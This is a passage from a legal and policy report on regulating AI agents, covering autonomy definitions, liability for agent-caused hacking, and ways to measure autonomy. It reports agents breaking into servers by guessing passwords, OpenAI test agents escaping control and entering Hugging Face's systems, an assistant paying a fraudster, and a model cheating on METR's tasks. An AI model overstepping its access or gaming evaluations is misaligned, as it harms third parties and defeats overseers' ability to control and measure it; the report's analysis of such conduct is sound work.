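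California requires a permit to test vehicles at Level 3 or above on public roads. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, Tesla classified the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it at all times. The department accepted this, so Tesla did not need a permit to let customers try the feature. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman argued that the feature was a Level 4 prototype under the standard that defines these levels, because Tesla meant it to drive without supervision eventually. In January 2022, the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of experts.

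Tesla and its critics could both appeal to design intent, because Tesla described the feature it was releasing and the critics described the product it was working toward. How well the cars drove could not settle the dispute. The EU's definition of intended purpose would have allowed more evidence because it includes promotional material, so a regulator could have considered the name "Full Self-Driving". But that would still have been evidence of what the company claimed, not of how much drivers were supervising.

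A threshold that is too high can also leave out risky systems. *Mind The Gap* surveys how eleven regulatory and policy frameworks define agentic AI and related terms. It warns that defining agentic AI as Level 4 or 5, on the paper's own scale rather than the one for cars, creates a safe harbor for Level 3 agents. A Level 3 agent uses a single model to plan and carry out several steps and does not persist between tasks, but it already has the tools and the agent loop that make an agent risky. For instance, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several other agents, so the freight company's assistant, which works alone, would not qualify.

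The Supervisor's description is guidance, not a legal test, so no company is using it to avoid regulation yet. But the warning matters for anyone drafting an autonomy rule, and it also applies to the paper's own proposed definition, which covers systems that act "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". A company could argue that its system falls outside this definition because an employee clicks "approve", even if the employee does so all day without reading.

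*Mind The Gap* goes further and rejects levels of autonomy because it sees autonomy as a structural change from a single output to a continuous loop. This argument is only partly convincing, because a person may approve every action within the loop, a few or none. The Anthropic data on automatic approvals showed users moving along that range. A rule could use the loop to decide which systems are agents, then count approvals to decide how autonomous they are.

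### The case for rules based on purpose

Purpose-based rules have the advantage that a company can know its duties before it sells anything. The high-risk rules require providers to assess and document a system before it goes on the market, when they have their own manual to consult but no record of how customers use the system. Lawmakers wanted this kind of certainty when they amended the definition of a safety component in 2026. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, the old wording did not make it clear enough to providers whether their systems qualified. A component now fulfills a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

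The same amendment shows how purpose can keep a rule proportionate. Lawmakers worried that the old definition would make the high-risk class too broad, so they clarified that systems intended solely for automation, convenience or efficiency do not fulfill a safety function. A trigger based on autonomy alone would cover the calculator that runs unsupervised in the background, which is highly autonomous but almost harmless. It could also miss hiring software that filters out qualified people while a manager approves every rejection, because that software has little autonomy. A rule based on how the software is used would cover it.

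The amended definition relies only partly on purpose. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its provider meant it to do. But Article 6(1) still depends on whether the provider intended the system to be used as such a component, so the test of effects is part of a test of purpose.

Rules based on purpose also give regulators some control over what a provider may sell. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor that wants to avoid the high-risk rules cannot market its product for high-risk uses, and authorities can check this in public documents. If a customer later changes the purpose, Article 25 moves the duties to the customer. That seems fair when the customer chose the change, but much less satisfactory when nobody chose it.

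These arguments are strongest for duties that apply before a sale, when there is little evidence beyond the provider's plans and some test results. They are weaker for duties that apply during use, because by then the freight company has a log of every email its assistant sent, and there is less reason to rely on a description the vendor wrote a year earlier.

### How far does foreseeability close the gap?

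A rule can start from purpose and also cover outcomes that the provider should have foreseen. The AI Act does this in three ways, which vary greatly in scope.

Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The part about other systems could describe many accidental agents, but the concept mainly affects what the provider of a high-risk system must plan for. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, because it is outside the intended purpose.

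Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system's intended purpose also includes foreseeable high-risk uses that the provider has not properly excluded. This would cover many accidental agents, since vendors usually advertise agents for a wide range of work. But a provider can still avoid the rule by writing narrow and consistent documents, and a court could reject the Commission's reading.

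The strongest test is in the new Article 5(1a), which applies from December 2, 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, explains that a provider can break this rule without intending its system to produce such material. A provider breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For deployers, the rule still depends on purpose, and it doesn't cover someone who generates such material by accident.

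Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents, such as a ban on selling a system if payments without human approval are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system has no adequate safeguard against them. A vendor could then no longer avoid responsibility by calling its product a drafting aid. But images are easier to regulate this way because an examiner can judge from the image itself whether it is forbidden, whereas a customer may want an agent to make payments without approval.

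*Mind The Gap* argues that all such tests have a deeper problem, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes along and the original developer cannot foresee any of them. This confuses the steps with the outcome. Nobody could have predicted which 12 applicants the assistant would invite or what it would write to the others, but a vendor whose product can read a mailbox and fill a calendar could expect that it might have to choose between people who want the same slot. The Act doesn't settle how specific a foreseeable outcome must be, and many cases will depend on that.

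Foreseeability therefore works best for agents that nobody planned but that a careful provider would have expected, such as one that appears when users switch off approval steps. It works less well for agents that customers assemble from several products. Each of the theater's four vendors could have foreseen something about its own service, but the agent appeared only when the clerk connected the services. Under wording like that of Article 5(1a), each vendor could argue that the clerk's scheduler was a significant technical modification, and the clerk could argue that she never had such a purpose.

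## Can liability work without proof of intent?

Liability rules determine who pays, or whom a court punishes, after harm occurs. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, they can apply to an accidental agent that nobody classified beforehand. But many require proof of what a person was thinking, and the standard varies a lot from rule to rule.

Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI agent to find out when her flour will arrive. The supplier's tracking page is down, so the agent guesses a password, gets into the supplier's server and corrupts the order file while searching it. The owner's liability could depend on any of five standards.

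| Standard | What a court must find about the owner |
|---|---|
| Intent | She wanted the agent to get into the server |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that it would, whether or not she wanted it to |
| Recklessness | She knew there was a serious risk that it would, and ran it anyway |
| Negligence | She may not have noticed the risk, but a careful owner would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing about her state of mind or her care, only that she ran the agent and it caused the damage |

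Serious crimes usually require purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence is the ordinary standard in civil claims for accidents. Strict liability traditionally covers activities such as blasting with explosives, which can hurt people even when everyone involved is careful.

### The missing element in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), mostly uses the top rows of the table. For example, it punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information, or who knowingly sends code and intentionally causes damage by doing so. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

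In the bakery case, the agent entered the server without authorization, obtained information and caused damage. The missing element is intentional access. The owner only asked about flour and didn't know that the agent would try a password. The agent chose to try one, but a court cannot convict a program. A company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits at work, but no settled rule similarly treats a program's choice as its owner's. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court has yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

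Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's analysis of that summer's incidents, compares three situations. If the owner tells the agent to hack the supplier, the agent is her tool, and she has the required intent. If she gives a vague order to an agent that she knows can hack, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as her knowing participation. If the agent breaks in without being asked and nobody could reasonably have anticipated it, intent or knowledge is much harder to prove.

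Prosecutors can partly get around this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which can treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. The doctrine might apply to an owner who stopped reading her agent's logs because she suspected it was guessing passwords. Alston & Bird add that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could also change the analysis. But willful blindness requires suspicion, so it doesn't cover someone who never thought about the risk. It also fits poorly when staff investigate a warning but misjudge it, as some at OpenAI seem to have done before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

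Cohen and colleagues see another route in section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled safeguards and ran a highly capable model with some connection to outside networks. That may well be reckless, but in this provision recklessness relates only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The next provision, (a)(5)(C), requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could bring a civil claim under the Act, but this has the same problem because only people harmed by a violation of the Act can bring one.

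The cited precedents don't remove the difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction. He intended the program to enter other people's computers but did not intend the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker deliberately sent a software update to customers' cars, and the update caused unintended damage. Both defendants planned the access but not its results, whereas the bakery did not plan its agent's access. OpenAI's case lies somewhere in between, since it wanted its agents to break into computers during the test, but not into Hugging Face's.

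A company's intent is easier to prove once someone has told it to stop, though the victim of a sudden break-in has no chance to do that. In a civil case described by Alston & Bird, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission, although the customers had consented. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The court didn't need proof that a person had directed each login.

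Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He pointed to two existing civil routes, state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

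### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. The bill has separate tests for the operators who run AI agents and the developers who make them. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, an operator would be liable under the CFAA for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking when it "knew, or had reason to know" of the agent's hacking capabilities. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block violations.

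"Reason to know" is an objective standard. A prosecutor would have to show only that a reasonable developer with the same information would have realized the agent could hack, not that anyone at the company believed it. The developer would need reason to know of the agent's general ability, not of a particular break-in. A developer could therefore be guilty even if nobody there wanted, expected or imagined an attack on a flour supplier.

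OpenAI could hardly have disputed this part of the test in July, since it was then measuring its models' hacking ability. After that summer, most developers of advanced models would probably have reason to know too. Trials would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and courts have little established practice for judging that. The developer test depends on capability rather than autonomy, so a developer could satisfy it either by making its model worse at hacking or by restricting what the model can do without approval.

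The operator test is less clear. A program has no awareness of risk, so it cannot be reckless in the usual sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as wanting users to be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which applies the test to the person's conduct. This is more workable, but it would protect a bakery owner from liability if she had no idea her agent might guess passwords.

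The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem for accidental agents. The theater clerk who connected four services with a scheduler thought she was saving some typing. If her system had broken into a rival's booking site, she could have argued that she never knowingly ran an AI agent. None of the four vendors had made an agent, so each could deny being its developer. The bill mainly addresses unplanned acts by systems that everyone knows are agents. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the office assistant that paid a fraudster from its own firm's account.

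*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not passed by November 9, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed what would follow if it passed. Congress had been out of session before the November elections, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation.

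Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In the bakery case, the third party would be the supplier, which has no contract with the company that made the agent.

California already has a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape civil liability merely by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new ground for suing, so the flour supplier would still have to prove negligence or find another rule that makes the owner liable. The owner could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

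Contracts can also affect who finally pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can determine how the bakery and the provider share a loss, but it doesn't normally bind the supplier, who never agreed to it.

### Judging conduct instead of minds

Ayres and Balkin approach the problem of intent by asking why the law considers a person's state of mind. In American defamation law, a public figure can win damages only if the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. This rule keeps fear of lawsuits from deterring people from discussing public affairs. A language model has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits, so they see no reason to extend the same protection to its output. They compare a chatbot's false statement to an injury from a badly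 designed product, where several companies along the chain of production could have reduced the risk.

They would instead judge the people behind the program by objective standards. In copyright, for example, a company that took reasonable steps to prevent infringement would be protected even if some infringing output got through. In the bakery case, a court would examine whether the developer had restricted password guessing and whether the owner had given the agent more access than the errand needed. The court could answer both questions from the logs and settings, without evidence of what either party had been thinking.

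Liability without proof of intent works better for compensation than for punishment. Criminal law requires a guilty mind partly because prison is meant for people who chose to do wrong, and that reason still applies to the people behind a program. If a court presumed that the agent intended to enter the server and attributed that intent to its owner, she could go to prison for a choice she never made. The Hawley-Murphy bill raises a milder version of this concern. Murphy has said that executives could face prison time, and the bill's "reason to know" standard would allow a criminal conviction for something close to negligence. Criminal law allows this only occasionally, for instance when careless driving kills someone.

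Reed and colleagues point out that solution autonomy makes an agent's actions harder to foresee, and objective standards don't remove this difficulty. A user who sets a harmful goal can hardly call the harm unexpected, but a user has a better defense if the goal was harmless and the system chose harmful means. Cases involving accidental agents are usually of this second kind.

The defense may weaken with time, because negligence law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. The bakery owner could not have predicted which password the agent would guess, but after widely reported break-ins by AI agents, a court might decide that she should have expected an agent with network access to try to get around obstacles. How much a small business should know about AI research is a hard question, but courts could reasonably expect a developer to know much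 more.

Strict liability avoids most of this. The supplier would have to show that the agent caused the damage, but it would not matter how careful anyone had been. Developers would have a financial reason to look for safeguards that no court would yet think to require. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. Under strict liability, the analysis would help only if writing it led the company to prevent the accident.

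Strict liability makes careful developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may discourage them from offering useful agents. The rule also has to specify which activities it covers. Applying it to all software would be far too broad. Applying it only to AI agents, or to systems that act without approval, would bring back the problem of defining and measuring autonomy.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

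Several plaintiffs are already testing claims that don't require proof that OpenAI intended the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state has to prove what OpenAI knew about its models and its test, which is much easier than proving that it meant to attack another company.

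California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it alleges in part that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The second is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. For this claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. No court has ruled on either claim.

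According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it also helps the state, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer crime statute. The statute's main offenses require a person to act knowingly, so this claim may face the same obstacle as one under the CFAA. The group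 must also show that the attack harmed it. It claims it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Could liability replace limits on autonomy?

Liability has an advantage over the autonomy rules that later sections examine, because a court can apply a negligence rule without defining an agent or deciding how autonomous a system is. The supplier can sue over the corrupted file whether a planned agent, an accidental one or a simple script caused the damage. The rule also adapts by itself, since what counts as reasonable care changes as people learn more about the technology.

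But a victim can normally sue only after the harm, and has to know who caused it. In July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion several days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. Cohen and colleagues report that when Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of them had not noticed. An attack on the software registry RubyGems in May took longer to explain. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later connected it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", and that OpenAI was still investigating. An accidental agent made from several vendors' services would be even harder to trace.

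Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs tests that carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth. A $20 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but a bad investment for the firm.

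One reply is compulsory insurance, which would provide money beyond the firm's own assets. An insurer that charged more for dangerous practices would also give the firm a reason to avoid them before any accident. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe larger than its reserves. To set a fair premium, an insurer would also want to know what an agent can do without approval, so it would have to measure autonomy even if the law did not require it.

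The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The court would add the part of the expected catastrophe that the firm could never be made to pay for:

extra damages = (chance of catastrophe × damage beyond the firm's means) ÷ chance of a near miss

In the example, the firm cannot pay for $450 billion of the damage, so the uncovered expected harm is $45 million. If the tests also have a 1 in 20 chance of a near miss, each near miss should cost the firm an extra $900 million. The firm's expected loss then rises to the full $50 million, and the $20 million safeguard becomes worth buying, as long as it also prevents near misses.

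American courts could not easily award $900 million for a near miss today. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a near miss that did $5 million of damage would usually allow less than $50 million. Punitive damages also usually require proof of malice or conscious disregard of a risk, so the defendant's state of mind would still matter. Legislators could change that requirement more easily than the limit on the amount, which rests on the Constitution. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Companies currently discover and disclose many of these incidents themselves. California's complaint, for example, relies on OpenAI's own report that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A penalty of $900 million per near miss would give companies a strong reason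 not to look for such incidents, unless another law required them to keep records and report.

Ordinary civil penalties are far too small to have the same effect. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, though the state could try to count them differently, such as by the number of people misled.

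Injunctions address the objection about timing more directly, because a court can order a company to change its behavior before the next accident. All these plaintiffs are seeking injunctions. The nonprofit wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Florida's attorney general, in another case against OpenAI, has asked a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

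The nonprofit's order would require OpenAI to achieve a result without specifying how, and OpenAI would probably have to restrict its agents' network access or require approval for some of their actions to comply. Florida's order would go further and make a judge responsible for something like a licensing system. In both cases, liability would result in limits on autonomy, but only for the company that was sued, and usually only after a first accident gave someone grounds to sue.

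## How can a system's autonomy be measured?

An insurer pricing policies by autonomy, or a regulator basing rules on it, would first have to choose which of three kinds to measure. Able autonomy is what a system could do by itself if nobody stopped it. Permitted autonomy is what its tools, accounts and approval settings let it do without a person. Actual autonomy is what it does in practice without a person.

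The office assistant that paid a fraudster acquired all three, but at different times. Its model could probably have handled supplier payments alone from the day the firm bought it. It had no permission until the manager connected the bank account and switched off the confirmation step. If no invoices had arrived for a month after that, it would have had the ability and permission but made no payments.

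Researchers have proposed measures based on the user's role, the system's code, the length of the tasks it can complete, records of its use and signals inside the model. These measures reflect different mixtures of what a system can do, what it is allowed to do and what it does in practice, so they often give different results for the same system.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues sort agents by what remains for the user to do.

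| Level | User's role | When the user is involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Throughout; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Often; both plan and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | When the agent wants feedback or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | When the agent is stuck or an action needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Never, except to watch or shut the agent off |

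One example illustrates the levels with a single agent, whose model and tools stay the same, that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1, the user looks for sources while the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3, the agent plans and writes the report but asks which literature to explore further. At Level 4, it asks only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report.

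Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies, such as government institutes or nonprofits, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these would require a renewal, so the office manager would have invalidated a certificate by connecting the bank account, whether or not she knew it.

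To find an agent's level, the examiner would first have it attempt a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reached a chosen threshold, it would count as Level 5. Otherwise the examiner would repeat the tasks while giving approvals, then while also giving feedback, and so on until the agent passed. A more capable agent will tend to pass earlier and get a higher level, which fits awkwardly with the paper's view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The test does detect firm limits on permission, because an agent with a built-in approval step would get stuck in the first round. But an agent that usually asks for approval, and carries on when nobody answers, could still be rated Level 5.

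The paper also allows the "user" to be another AI system. If a planning agent approves every action of a payments agent, the payments agent is at Level 4 even though no person is involved. An examiner applying a rule about human direction would therefore have to follow the chain of agents up to a person.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale depends more on how much of the work a system does alone. A Level 3 system performs most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions. A Level 4 system performs every task alone under certain conditions and needs human oversight outside them. They placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at Level 3, along with AlphaGo, which needed people to start its games and deal with technical problems. Level 4 means something different on Feng and colleagues' scale, where a person still signs off on important actions. A self-driving car at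 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's Level 4 usually needs nobody.

A third scale, proposed in Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), is meant for assigning liability for harm. It is modeled on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The scale sorts AI agents into five levels by the range of their functions, who decides when and how they act, and their access to outside tools. Users would carry most of the liability at the lower levels, and developers would carry more at the top.

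The brief's treatment of Level 3 shows how hard it is to draw the line between user and developer responsibility. Its summary says responsibility starts moving toward developers at this level, but its main text groups Level 3 with the agents for which users are liable. Interface acknowledges that researchers still have to work out how to measure the levels. It also warns that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if less control always means less liability.

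### Code inspection

Reading a system's code is cheaper and safer than running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Three researchers rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

- the actions it can take;
- the environment it runs in;
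- how its agents' interactions are organized;
- whether it consults a person;
- whether anyone can observe what it does.

The ratings depended largely on particular settings in the code. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input. An application got the lower rating if its agents always asked for input, the middle rating if they ran until a person ended the task or if the settings were mixed, and the higher rating if they never asked for input.

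Eight of the ten applications got the higher rating for actions, generally because they could run any code the model wrote. Seven got it for never consulting a person. Only three got it for letting their agents interact without limit, and none got it for observability, since all ten had some kind of log or display. A single overall score would have hidden how ratings varied within an application. GPT-Academic, for instance, always consulted a person but got the higher rating for its actions, its environment and the organization of its agents.

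The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which is good for a first attempt, but only 0.30 for actions, a serious weakness because a regulator would particularly want to know what an agent can do. Developers can also add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the standard settings don't reveal everything.

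Code inspection also misses anything that appears only when the system runs. For example, a person may talk to one agent while several others work under it without human input, and the code will still contain a human in the loop. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer depends on which actions need approval.

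Whether an inspector can spot an accidental agent depends largely on whose code the inspector reads. An inspector who read the theater clerk's scheduler would have noticed at once that it had no end date, but one who read the four vendors' products would have found nothing unusual.

### Task length

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do alone is METR's 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the system itself runs. A system with a five-hour horizon might do five hours of a programmer's work in 20 minutes.

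METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the system's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the system has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 1, a system would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR fits *h* and *β* to the observed successes and failures.

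The method works poorly for the strongest models because the suite has few tasks hard enough for them. If a model completes nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is outside the range of the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR's overview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), therefore treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

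Even estimates well below that limit can be imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. A four-hour legal threshold would have fallen within that range, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World reports three estimates of the model's horizon, depending on how METR treated these attempts:

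| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

A made-up example shows how the same results can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the five cheating attempts leaves three successes out of five, or 60%, but with half as much data. In METR's case, the range was so wide because discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement.

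METR's usual rule gives a lower score to a system that gets around its instructions without help. This makes sense for measuring honest skill, but it is odd if the score is supposed to represent autonomy, because such a system may need more supervision than one that follows its instructions.

A time horizon also doesn't measure what a system is allowed to do. METR's figure for a model is the same whether a customer uses the model to draft letters or to move money.

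### Records of real use

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured actual autonomy from millions of interactions with its models. For Claude Code, its programming agent, it recorded how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

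This increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that greater trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and that people were using less autonomy than the models could handle. The comparison with METR's figures also suggests unused ability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while one of the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes. But the first figure is human working time and the second is the agent's running time, so the difference between them does not measure how much ability went unused.

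Run length is a poor proxy for autonomy. A system looks less autonomous by this measure if it uses a faster model or divides a job among several subagents, because it finishes the same work sooner.

Records of human involvement are more informative, although they can also give conflicting evidence about autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code relied more on automatic approval than new users did, but they also interrupted the system more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how closely they were watching during the other 91% of turns.

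Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by customers who build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Automated checks of whether a system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are Claude's judgments about other uses of Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could.

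Lassiter and Bent describe a simpler score in their survey of agent metrics:

interventions per step = total human interventions ÷ total steps taken by the agent

An intervention can be an approval, a reversal or another correction. Calculating the score doesn't require judging how independent an action seems, but the score treats all approvals alike. A clerk who approves 50 payments without reading them has the same effect on the score as one who checks every account number.

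The biggest problem is access to complete records. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one run of an agent. It therefore has partial records of many customers' systems, and the full record of each system is available only to the customer that runs it. Records also go out of date quickly. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

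### Signals inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose looking inside the model to measure agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal and changes its strategy when blocked. Only independent operation is close to what this report calls autonomy.

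As a language model processes text, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, which is a simple formula that calculates a score from these numbers. Earlier work used probes to read a chatbot's internal picture of its user, such as the user's age or education, and to change that picture. Boddy and Joseph would train probes on scenarios with several steps and use one of them, the "reader", to score each dimension of agency. They would then adjust the activations:

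h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α_d × v_{d,ℓ}

- *ℓ* is the layer, and *h_ℓ* is its activations.
- *d* is the dimension, such as persistence.
- *v_{d,ℓ}* is the direction in which a second probe, the "control probe", would move the activations at that layer to change that dimension.
- *α_d* is how far to move them, with a negative value reversing the direction.
- The arrow means that the result replaces the old activations.

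An operator would choose a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension. If the target for persistence were −0.5 and the reader's score were 0.3, a controller would keep changing *α_d* until the score reached the target. An *α_d* of 1 would correspond to a shift of one standard deviation in the reader's raw score on a set of calibration examples.

Boddy and Joseph proposed this without running experiments. They wrote that it still needed validation across different domains and types of agents, though they already suggested uses for it in testing, insurance and legal ceilings on agency. The first experiments should test whether the probes detect persistence itself or only text about persistence. Boddy and Joseph would choose which layers to adjust by checking which ones most affect behavior in new tasks. That is a sensible precaution, but a controller that aims for a certain score could still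 change the score more than the behavior.

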